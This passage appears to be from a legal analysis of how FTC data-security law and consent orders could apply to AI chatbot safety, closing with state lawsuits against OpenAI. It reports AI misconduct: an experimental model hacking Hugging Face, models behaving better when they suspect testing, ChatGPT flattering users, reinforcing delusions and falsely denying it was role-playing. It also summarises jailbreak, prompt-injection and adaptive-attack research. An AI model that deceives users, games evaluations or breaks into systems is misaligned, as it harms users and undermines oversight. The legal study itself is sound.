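A federal appeals court therefore gave limited support to Solove and Hartzog's account. The court decided only that the case against Wyndham could go ahead, and the company settled before anyone proved that its security was unfair.

### LabMD and the exposed file

LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, took its case further. In 2005 its billing manager broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on her work computer to download music and videos. She let other LimeWire users see her "My Documents" folder. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of about 9,300 patients. Between two and five million people were on the network at any time.

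Tiversa, a data security company, found and downloaded the file in February 2008. It offered to sell LabMD help and falsely claimed that other people were downloading copies. After LabMD refused, Tiversa gave the FTC a list of companies that had suffered breaches. The list included none of Tiversa's clients, and its chief executive told an employee to put LabMD at the top, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016).

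In 2013, the FTC issued a complaint alleging that LabMD's data security was unfair. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the agency hadn't shown that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. Nobody had proved that anyone besides Tiversa had downloaded the file.

In July 2016 the commissioners voted 3–0 to reverse the judge. They held that revealing sensitive medical information is a substantial injury even if no thief ever uses it. They also held that leaving the file on the network for 11 months was likely to cause injury, since identity thieves could do serious damage with it. The FTC said LabMD lacked "even basic precautions", such as a system to detect intruders and proper security training for employees.

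By then LabMD had closed, which it blamed on the cost of the FTC's investigation. It had less than $5,000 in cash and relied on lawyers who worked for free. The Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while the company appealed and questioned both of the agency's theories. The judges weren't sure that a purely intangible harm could count, because Congress had based the injury test on a policy that generally excluded emotional harm. They also rejected the FTC's view that a practice can be "likely" to cause injury when the chance of injury is low but the possible harm is great.

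The court's reading of "likely" would be a serious problem for a case about a small risk of catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. But that reading isn't binding, because the court was deciding only whether to suspend the order.

The Eleventh Circuit decided the appeal in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) without settling the dispute over exposure. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair. It also said that a practice that causes substantial injury is unfair only if it violates a standard found in a statute, the Constitution or the common law. That requirement is hard to reconcile with section 45(n)'s limits on the use of public policy. The court found the standard for LabMD in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. The FTC could rely on the same law in a case about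 a chatbot.

LabMD won because of the order's wording. The FTC had told it to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, without telling it to stop doing anything in particular. The judges imagined the agency returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some security measure. Equally qualified experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a reasonable program needed that measure, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. If the judge required it anyway, the FTC could come back for another measure and then another, until the court was managing LabMD's business. The judges struck down the order because they thought it wrong to threaten a company with fines of up to $41,484 per violation for disobeying terms that nobody could interpret.

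The appeals court would have accepted a narrower order, such as one telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC's Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling doesn't affect the agency's power over deceptive security claims. But an FTC order telling a developer to make its chatbot "reasonably safe" might not be enforceable. The order would have to specify the safeguard or the test. The agency has written more detailed security orders since the ruling.

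In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The FTC will therefore find it harder to persuade a court that "likely" can include small risks. But developers will probably find it harder to demand "ascertainable certainty", because the Third Circuit linked that test to deference.

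### GoDaddy, Illuminate and a faulty program

The FTC still uses the reasonableness standard. In January 2025 it accused GoDaddy, a web hosting company with about five million customers, of poor security that led to several breaches between 2019 and 2022. The agency alleged that GoDaddy hadn't tracked software updates, properly monitored its systems for threats or separated its shared hosting from less secure parts of its network. It also alleged that the company had misled customers about its security. The FTC announced a settlement with GoDaddy when Lina Khan was chair and made it final that May under Ferguson.

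Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to manage student records. In December 2021, a hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier and reached the data of 10.1 million students. The company had stored students' information in readable text. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned the company about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach. Illuminate's privacy policy said, "We protect your data like it's our own," GovTech reported.

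The FTC's complaint against Illuminate combines theories the agency had developed since 2002. One count alleges that the company's poor security was unfair, and two allege that it misrepresented its security and how quickly it would report a breach. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* quotes the agency as saying that Illuminate could have prevented the failures with "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures". The FTC announced the settlement in December 2025 and finalized it in June 2026, after tightening the limits on what data the company may keep. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) attributes many of the changes to EPIC's comments.

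A settlement that the FTC proposed at about the same time is even more relevant to AI, because the complaint concerned how a company built and released a product, not just how it stored people's data. Illusory Systems ran Nomad, a service for moving digital assets between blockchains. Its programmers introduced a flaw into the code, and in 2022 attackers used it to take more than $100 million. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that the company's software development practices were unreasonable.

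### Applying the standard to model safety

This law requires a chatbot developer that stores users' conversations to secure them, just as Illuminate had to secure student records. It is less certain whether the developer must also take reasonable care over what its model says and does, but the FTC could base a complaint on failures like those in the security cases.

| Allegation in a security case | Similar allegation against an AI developer |
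|---|---|
| Eli Lilly used a new program without testing it first | Released an update without running its usual safety tests |
| Wyndham didn't look for malware from an earlier attack | Did nothing about a published trick for getting around its model's refusals |
| BJ's kept card data it no longer needed | Gave a model access to accounts it didn't need for its task |
| Illuminate didn't fix weaknesses a vendor had reported | Ignored an outside tester's warning |

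These allegations are about procedure, so the FTC wouldn't have to decide exactly how safe a model must be. But the agency succeeded in data security partly because that problem has features that model safety only sometimes shares.

Hackers mostly broke into the companies in the data security cases by familiar methods, such as guessing passwords. Some attacks on chatbots are just as familiar. Users disguise a dangerous request as fiction or spread it over several messages. Outsiders hide instructions in a web page for the model to read, a method called prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first on its 2025 list for language model applications. A developer would struggle to argue that these attacks were unforeseeable.

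But many harmful answers don't involve an attack. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide seems to have asked ChatGPT an ordinary question about diet. In a case like his, the FTC would need to show that the developer should have foreseen the mistake, and it would have no earlier break-in to cite as evidence.

**Recognized standards.** The FTC could compare BJ's practices with the banks' rules and Wyndham's with the FTC's own security guide. AI developers have guides too. In 2024 NIST, the federal standards agency, published a profile for generative AI that describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, including testing before release. The profile is voluntary and doesn't set a limit on how many dangerous answers a model may give.

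AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a numerical standard. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including suicide and self-harm. When it launched in December 2024, a system could earn the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses broke the rules. But that version tested responses to single messages, not long conversations.

Unlike a password check, a safety test can also give a misleadingly good score if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. The FTC could reasonably fault a developer that never tested how its chatbot handles self-harm, but it would have much more trouble faulting one that ran the usual tests and missed a problem.

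Illuminate could have closed a former employee's account in minutes, but AI developers have no equally reliable way to stop a model from giving dangerous answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against people who try to trick language models. Most of the defenses had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack. Attacks adapted to each defense got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

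Separate filters can work better on a narrow subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but increased wrongful refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a version that needs much less computing. If a developer knew of a serious danger and left out a filter like this, the FTC could compare costs and benefits much as the Third Circuit described. For subtler problems, such as a chatbot that gradually reinforces a delusion, the agency would first have to show that an effective fix existed.

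Some precautions are inexpensive even when no filter works. A developer can rerun its old safety tests before an update, or go back to the previous version if the new one does worse. The FTC's best case would probably be against a developer that skipped steps like these after a warning.

Data security cases involve an identifiable breach. LabMD and the FTC disagreed about whether the exposed file had hurt anyone, but they agreed that it had left the company's computer. With a chatbot, people have to agree that an answer was dangerous, and the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI often disagreed. But the developer may have a record of every conversation, so the evidence can be better than in a hacking case once investigators know what to look for.

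Break-ins by AI models are much easier to identify. When a model under test enters another organization's computers without permission, this resembles an ordinary security breach, except that the intruder is the developer's own product. The developer couldn't argue, as Wyndham did, that it was the victim of a crime.

Wyndham and its guests both wanted to keep hackers out, and no guest wanted weaker passwords on the hotel's computers. But guests and banks bore much of the cost of a breach, so Wyndham had less reason to spend money on preventing one.

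Chatbot users often want what a safeguard would block. A novelist may want a realistic poisoning scene, and a person in crisis may ask for a method of suicide. A company can also profit by giving people things they like that harm their health. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later explained that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The FTC can't treat every popular feature as a security flaw, because some users would lose something they value. It would have a stronger case where users and the developer plainly want the same thing, such as a correct drug dose or an agent that stays out of other people's computers.

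## What consent orders require and what penalties follow

If the FTC accused a developer of careless testing and the developer settled, the agency would probably adapt an order it already uses in data security cases. One of the most recent, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, was issued against a school software company on June 5, 2026, and runs for ten years. Many of its clauses would still make sense if they covered dangerous answers instead of stolen data.

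### The clauses of a security order

The order bars Illuminate from misrepresenting how well it protects personal information or how quickly it will report a breach. It gives the company 90 days to set up a written security program and put a qualified employee in charge. That employee must report to the board at least once a year and within 30 days of any breach the company must report to the government. Illuminate must also reassess its risks every year and within 120 days of such a breach.

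Some of the required safeguards have the kind of detail that LabMD's order lacked. Illuminate must scan its network for weaknesses every four months and run penetration tests (simulated attacks) every year. It must cut off employees' access within 30 days after they stop needing it, which would have blocked the hacker who used a departed employee's login. Employees must give a second proof of identity when they sign in to systems with student data, and codes sent by text message don't count.

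An outside assessor must review Illuminate's program after about the first six months, and then every two years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor must state how many hours each team member worked and explain why the evidence was sufficient, and can't base any finding mainly on management's word. Each year the company's chief information security officer must certify that the company is complying. If Illuminate notifies another government body of a breach, it has 14 days to send the FTC a report. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company.

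The next table converts these clauses into duties for a chatbot developer.

| Clause in the Illuminate order | Possible duty for a developer | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements about security | No false statements about refusal rates, test coverage or outside testing | Yes |
| Written program, with one person in charge | Written safety program and a named safety officer | Yes, though a court can check that it exists more easily than whether it is any good |
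| Yearly risk assessment, and another after a breach | Assessment before each major release and after a serious incident | Yes for the deadlines; less so for which risks it must cover |
| Scans every four months, yearly penetration tests | A fixed set of test conversations before each release | Yes, if the order names the test and the passing score |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Regular checks of a sample of conversations for dangerous answers | Yes, if the order sets the sample size and defines "dangerous" |
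| Outside assessment every two years | Testing by independent evaluators with access to the released version | Yes for access and independence; less so for whether the safeguards work |
| Breach report within 14 days | Report of a death, serious injury or break-in linked to the model | Yes, if the order says what counts as a link |
| Yearly certification by an executive | The same | Yes |
| Ten-year term | The same | Yes |

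The testing clause would be the hardest to write. An order might require a developer to run 5,000 test conversations about self-harm before each release, at least half of them long, and to hold the release if more than 25 replies are dangerous. A judge could enforce that, provided the order specified who decides which replies are dangerous.

Chance would still affect the results. A chatbot that gives dangerous replies in 0.7% of such conversations would produce 35 dangerous replies per test on average, but it would still pass about one time in 20. A developer could rerun the test until the chatbot passed, so the order should require the developer to report every run.

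A fixed safety test would also go out of date long before a ten-year order expired. The Illuminate order's clause on signing in avoids this problem by letting the company switch to another widely adopted method that is at least as secure, if the Commission approves it in writing. Under a similar clause, a developer could propose a better safety test without going back to court.

An assessment every two years would be too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about a month apart, so the assessor would mostly be reviewing models no longer in use. The developer would need outside testing timed to its releases.

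Illuminate must report a breach to the FTC only when another law already requires it to notify a government body. Most chatbot injuries trigger no such duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but a teenager's overdose would not ordinarily be one. An AI order would therefore need its own definition of a reportable incident. Even then, the developer would sometimes learn of an injury only when the family sued.

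In December 2025, the FTC proposed an order against Illusory Systems, the company behind the Nomad service for moving digital assets, that includes a clause even better suited to AI agents. FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* covers systems that can take irrevocable actions, such as unrecoverable transfers of money. The company must be able to "quickly pause or limit" such a system if it behaves unexpectedly. If this is technically infeasible, an executive must explain why under penalty of perjury.

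A similar clause for a developer could cover agents that send payments, delete files or operate other companies' software. The FTC could test compliance by asking the developer to stop an agent and timing how long it took. The developer wouldn't have to predict every way the agent might go wrong.

### The Rite Aid order

The closest thing to an AI safety order came from a case about Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it had listed as shoplifters or troublemakers. When a camera image seemed to match a picture on the list, the system alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

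The FTC alleged in a December 2023 complaint that Rite Aid had bought facial recognition technology from two outside vendors without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The contract with one vendor disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. According to the FTC's guidance on the case, Rite Aid regularly used blurry pictures in violation of its own policies, told employees little or nothing about false matches, and didn't test or track the system's accuracy. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single picture to over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

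The FTC charged that this was unfair, not deceptive, and also alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order on data security. The unfairness charge matters for AI developers because it concerned a system's wrong outputs and the company's failure to measure them. A business that adds a chatbot to its service could face a similar charge if it assumed that the developer had tested the chatbot for that use.

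Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to destroy the photos and videos it had used, and 60 days to identify the third parties it had shared them with and tell those parties to destroy their copies. It also had to destroy any models or algorithms derived from those images.

The order's testing duties apply to any face recognition Rite Aid is later permitted to use, and to other automated systems that use biometric information to track people or flag them as security risks. Before using such a system, Rite Aid would have to assess its risks in writing. It would then have to test the system at least once a year, under conditions close to actual use, and check whether errors fell more heavily on some groups. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition* lists physical and financial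 harm, stigma and "severe emotional distress" among the harms the program must address. If Rite Aid couldn't control the risks, it would have to stop using the system, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* reported that Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order a "baseline" for an algorithmic fairness program. It would be a reasonable starting point for chatbots too. A developer required to test under realistic conditions couldn't rely on single-message tests if its users have long conversations. Once a company has agreed to guard against severe emotional distress, the FTC doesn't have to prove that such distress is a substantial injury each time it enforces the order.

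But the duty to stop using a system if its risks can't be controlled is vague. Every general-purpose chatbot has some risks that its developer can't fully control, and a judge would need to know how much risk is too much. Complying could also be harder for a developer, which might have little left to sell if it had to withdraw its main model, whereas Rite Aid could turn off its cameras' face recognition and go on selling medicine.

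Nobody has tested the terms of the Rite Aid order in practice. FTC records show that a federal judge entered the order in February 2024, but both sides had already agreed to it. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the five-year ban would have ended.

### Orders to delete a model

Rite Aid had to destroy its algorithms because the FTC had begun treating algorithms as the product of misused data. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, covered algorithms derived from information the firm had taken through a Facebook app, according to Digiday.

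The better-known example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete intellectual property as well as the data used to develop it.

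In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms. The FTC alleged that the company's Kurbo app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW had to delete the data and any models built on it. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because the case involved a federal law on children's online privacy.

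The reasoning in these cases is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared deletion with making a seller give up money it earned by deceiving people, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order a "course correction". JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google and Facebook paid fines but kept their algorithms.

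This reasoning would cover a chatbot trained on children's conversations that the developer collected illegally, but not one that gives dangerous advice after being trained on lawful data, because its developer has no misused data to profit from. For the second chatbot, the FTC would have to argue that deletion was necessary to prevent more injuries. Since Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC (1946), courts have required the agency's remedies to be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. If taking the chatbot offline until it was fixed would prevent the same injuries, a judge might well consider deletion excessive.

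Deletion makes more sense if the model is dangerous even when nobody is using it. For example, if a model can help people build weapons and the developer can't protect its parameters from thieves, taking the model offline wouldn't prevent theft, but deleting it would. However, if the developer has already published the parameters, other people have copies, so deleting its own copy would achieve very little.

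The words "in whole or in part" could also have much larger consequences for a generative model than for Everalbum's software. Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. An order with the Everalbum wording might therefore require a company to delete several generations of models because of one fault in the first. The FTC could avoid this by naming the models to be deleted.

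LexBlog argued that a large company could absorb the loss of a few models and rebuild them within days or weeks. That may be true of a small face recognition model, but a leading generative model takes far more time and money to train. The threat of deletion would therefore give its developer a strong reason to settle, even in a case it might win. One advantage of ordering deletion, rather than requiring a company to be "reasonably safe", is that a judge can tell whether the company has complied.

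### What the FTC can collect for a first violation

In AMG, the Supreme Court overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business, according to Morrison Foerster (2021). The decision removed what the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes as the FTC's main way of getting money from first-time violators. The agency now has three slower ways to get money from them.

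Section 19 of the FTC Act lets the agency sue for refunds or damages once it has won an administrative case and any appeal. It generally has to start the administrative case within three years of the conduct. The case and appeal can take years. The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in 2013 and lost the appeal in 2018.

The FTC might meet Section 19's "dishonest or fraudulent" standard if a developer invented a test result, but probably not if it sincerely relied on a weak test. Refunds would also do little for people who use a chatbot for free.

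The FTC can also write a rule against specific safety claims or practices. A company that knowingly violates an FTC rule can owe penalties for the first violation, and the agency can go straight to court for refunds. But the FTC must first show that the practice is prevalent, publish an early notice and then a proposed rule, and offer a hearing at which people may be able to question witnesses. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. The 2024 rule on fake reviews took 21 months from the first notice to the final version, even though the practice was common and had few public defenders. A rule on chatbot safety would probably take longer, because developers would dispute almost every definition.

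The third route depends on an earlier case against another company. Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You* explains that the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive, if the agency had already found so in an order. The FTC sends companies notice of these orders so that they can't plead ignorance. But the statute excludes consent orders, so the settlements with Workado, IntelliVision and DoNotPay don't count. If the FTC won a contested administrative case over a chatbot safety claim, it could send that decision to every other developer as notice.

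### What it costs to violate an order

A company that violates a final FTC order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The FTC set this amount in January 2025. Agencies usually raise their penalties for inflation each year, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains that White House budget guidance kept them at 2025 levels this year.

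The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company continuously fails to obey an order, each day is a separate offense, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* points out. A developer that skipped a required safety test and sold the model for 60 days could owe about $3.2 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. If the same developer sent 10,000 customers a false claim about the test and the court counted each message as a violation, the maximum would be about $531 million.

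Courts rarely impose penalties near the maximum when there are many violations. In United States v. Reader's Digest Association (1981), a federal appeals court agreed that each of nearly 18 million mailings had violated a consent order. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the publisher would have owed almost $180 billion. It paid $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. Judges consider how much the company was to blame, whether it acted in good faith and how much it can pay.

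These penalties apply to the FTC's own administrative orders. When a federal judge has entered the order, as in the Rite Aid and Evolv cases, the FTC instead asks the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge can then order the company to compensate consumers or fine it until it complies.

A first false safety claim usually carries no FTC penalty, though state law may impose one. The same claim can be expensive for a developer already under an order.

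### Whether orders change what companies do

Facebook and Twitter both violated FTC orders. Facebook's 2012 order settled charges that the company had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The order required a privacy program and outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users again, partly by letting apps collect data about their users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and the largest penalty the FTC had ever obtained.

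Twitter signed its consent order in 2011, after hackers gained control of accounts. From 2013 to 2019, it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use this information to target ads. More than 140 million people provided it. In 2022 the company paid $150 million, about a dollar per person, and accepted a stricter order that runs until 2042.

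The outside assessments don't seem to have helped much. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy program for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Journalists revealed the scale of that problem to the public in 2018, and Twitter disclosed its misuse of phone numbers in 2019.

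The lawyer Megan Gray studied such assessments in 2018 and criticized them for relying heavily on the companies' own assertions. She also pointed out that an "assessment" can be much less demanding than an audit. The Illuminate order partly addresses this criticism by forbidding assessors to rely mainly on management's word. But the company still chooses the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and pays for the assessment, so an assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. In an order about AI, the FTC could also require evaluators to test the released model themselves and report directly to the agency.

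Two famous violations don't show that most orders fail, because companies that comply don't make the news and nobody can observe what Facebook would have done without an order. Some evidence also suggests that Twitter's order worked. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he told employees to give outside writers full access to its systems. Security staff worried that this would violate the order and stopped the writers from getting direct access. Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog, cites the staff's intervention as a reason to keep the order in force. An employee at an AI developer could use an order in the same way, since "this would violate a federal order" is harder for an executive to dismiss than "this would violate our safety framework".

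Companies can also spend years fighting an order. In 2023, the FTC proposed tightening the order that Meta, then called Facebook, had accepted along with a $5 billion penalty. A lawyer for Meta has told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. X, formerly Twitter, asked a court in 2023 to end its order and complained that the FTC had sent it 16 demand letters since Musk's takeover (Fortune, 2023). The judge replied, in effect, that he lacked authority to end an order the FTC had issued, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*.

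In May 2026, X asked the FTC for relief from its consent order. The company argued that everyone responsible for the original failures has left and that the order costs it millions of dollars for no useful purpose (FTC, 2026). The California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026) calls the petition a "pardon request". The FTC has not announced a decision. It set aside Rytr's order in 2025, but around the same time it refused to release the founder of SpyFone, which had sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones.

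The FTC is also reconsidering how long orders should last. MLex (2026) reported that Chairman Ferguson has told staff to review the 20-year default, which dates from 1995. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, he has suggested that an order's length should depend on how serious the conduct was and how likely the company is to repeat it. The Illuminate order and the proposed Illusory order already set ten-year terms.

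Kelley Drye's *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* argues for shorter orders because companies generally commit violations in the first few years. Twitter's record supports this, since it began misusing phone numbers two years after signing its order. But the FTC didn't obtain a penalty until 2022, when the order was 11 years old. The FTC can seek penalties after an order expires, but only for violations committed while the order was in force, and federal law generally gives the agency five years to sue. If Twitter's order had expired after five years, in 2016, the company could have kept misusing the numbers without violating it.

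A short order might suit a model developer better than it suited Twitter, because a specific safety test will be obsolete within a few years. But the ban on false safety claims won't go out of date, and an honest company can easily obey it. The FTC could let the testing duties expire after five years and keep the ban for 20.

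## State lawsuits against chatbot companies

A state attorney general can usually seek a penalty for a developer's first false safety claim, while the FTC generally needs an earlier order or a specific rule to do so. Among the states suing OpenAI, Florida allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Idaho and West Virginia up to $5,000, and Iowa up to $40,000.

Many states reserve these penalties for willful violations, but willfulness can be fairly easy to prove. In Florida, a company acts willfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A developer that ignored its own bad test results could meet that standard even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone.

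Some states also define unfairness more broadly than the FTC does. The Florida Supreme Court has described an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". This definition is close to the test the FTC used before 1980, and it might let Florida challenge a callous reply to a suicidal teenager without proving that the reply caused an injury. Kansas bans unconscionable practices, and its statute requires judges to consider whether a seller took advantage of someone who couldn't protect their own interests, a description that fits children and people in crisis well.

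Other states have laws closer to federal law. Iowa defines an unfair practice in almost the same terms as the FTC's three-part test. Florida's statute requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, and a Florida appeals court applied the three-part test in a 2014 case against Porsche. Florida has therefore pleaded both versions against OpenAI.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

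Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's consumer protection statute through unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and the illegal collection of data from children under 13. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harming the health or safety of the community.

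Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman mainly challenges the claims that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A LinkedIn advertisement also told parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Of the three claims, "always-on" is the easiest to check. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version doesn't verify ages and that a teenager's account doesn't have to be linked to a parent's. If ChatGPT treats a 14-year-old as an adult, its protections for teenagers aren't always on. OpenAI will probably dispute the facts, since it announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18.

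In its complaint, Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, fed delusions, and told a teenager that he could safely combine two drugs, which then killed him. The state also alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman who killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in 2025. Other alleged harms include addiction, weaker critical thinking, bad tax advice, and invented court cases that led judges to fine lawyers.

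Many of these accounts come from news reports and other people's lawsuits, and several of the events happened outside Florida. Adam Raine lived in California, and Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough, lives in Canada. Their cases could help show what OpenAI knew, but the company will argue that Florida can't collect penalties for conversations with people elsewhere.

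Paragraph 64 follows the unfairness test part by part, alleging that the harms to Florida consumers are substantial, that they outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT, and that consumers can't reasonably avoid them. But the paragraph ends a passage about unreliable answers, and it is hard to prove that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harms those cause. For example, a lawyer fined over a brief could easily have avoided the fine by looking up the cases it cites.

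Florida repeats the test in paragraph 103 for violence and self-harm, and in paragraph 125 for cognitive decline. In both, it argues that people can't avoid the dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to warn them. The same argument succeeded against International Harvester, whose customers didn't know that their tractors could spray burning fuel. A parent wouldn't learn about the dangers Florida describes from a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

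The state has made the second part of the test harder than it needs to be by weighing the harms against every benefit of using ChatGPT. It would do better to rely on the narrower practices listed in its first count, such as failing to verify ages and releasing the product without enough testing.

### Statements, outputs and design

Some of Florida's claims depend on what OpenAI told the public. Others would survive even if the company had never advertised ChatGPT.

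| Florida's allegation | What it rests on | What would help prove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI falsely said ChatGPT was safe | Statements | Advertisements, and tests showing how often the teen protections failed |
| OpenAI falsely said ChatGPT could do complex tasks | Statements | Error rates on the advertised tasks |
| OpenAI falsely said it tested ChatGPT adequately | Statements | A public promise about testing, and records showing that OpenAI broke it |
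| ChatGPT posed as having human feelings | Outputs, treated as statements | Transcripts, and evidence of what users believed |
| ChatGPT gave tips on self-harm and mass murder | Outputs | Transcripts, and evidence that the replies contributed to injuries |
| ChatGPT encouraged compulsive use | Design | Internal experiments on what kept users talking |
| OpenAI didn't verify ages or get parents' consent | Design | Sign-up procedures and records of underage users |
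| OpenAI didn't warn of the dangers | Omission | Incident reports showing what it knew |

The claim about testing has the most dramatic evidence. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release, cutting months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, these allegations would strongly support the negligence counts. But to prove deception, Florida must also identify a public statement that the rushed testing made false, and none of the advertisements it describes includes a claim about how long OpenAI tests a model.

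The complaint contains one specific broken promise. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. The state doesn't include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because it led few people to choose ChatGPT.

Florida also treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language as deceptive. Most adults know that they are talking to a program, so the pronoun alone is a weak basis for a case. The conversations with Brooks are better evidence. Whenever he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it falsely assured him that it wasn't and that his discovery was real. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the same theory further, and he bought one immediately.

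Another obstacle for the counts about deaths is that Florida's consumer protection statute doesn't apply to "a claim for personal injury or death". The state can reply that it wants penalties and a court order, not compensation for the victims. The exclusion matters much less for the advertising counts, since a false safety claim violates the statute whether or not anyone dies. Florida's negligence and product liability counts don't depend on the statute, but OpenAI can argue that only the victims and their families may sue over those injuries.

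Florida is suing Altman personally as well. Its statute allows claims against officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The allegation that he overruled the safety staff therefore matters more than the complaint's long account of his earlier career, since a reputation for dishonesty doesn't show that he approved a particular advertisement.

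### Eight more states

On June 12, eleven days after Florida sued, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In August, fifteen states wrote to the company demanding that it explain how one of its experimental models had hacked Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued.

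The states make the same basic argument in these eight suits. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and seem compassionate so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violence. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about all this.

| Basis | Allegations in the October suits |
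|---|---|
| Statements | OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested |
| Outputs | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others; in Arizona's suit, it also discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends |
| Design | OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and falsely compassionate; in Iowa's suit, it also failed to restrict minors' use |
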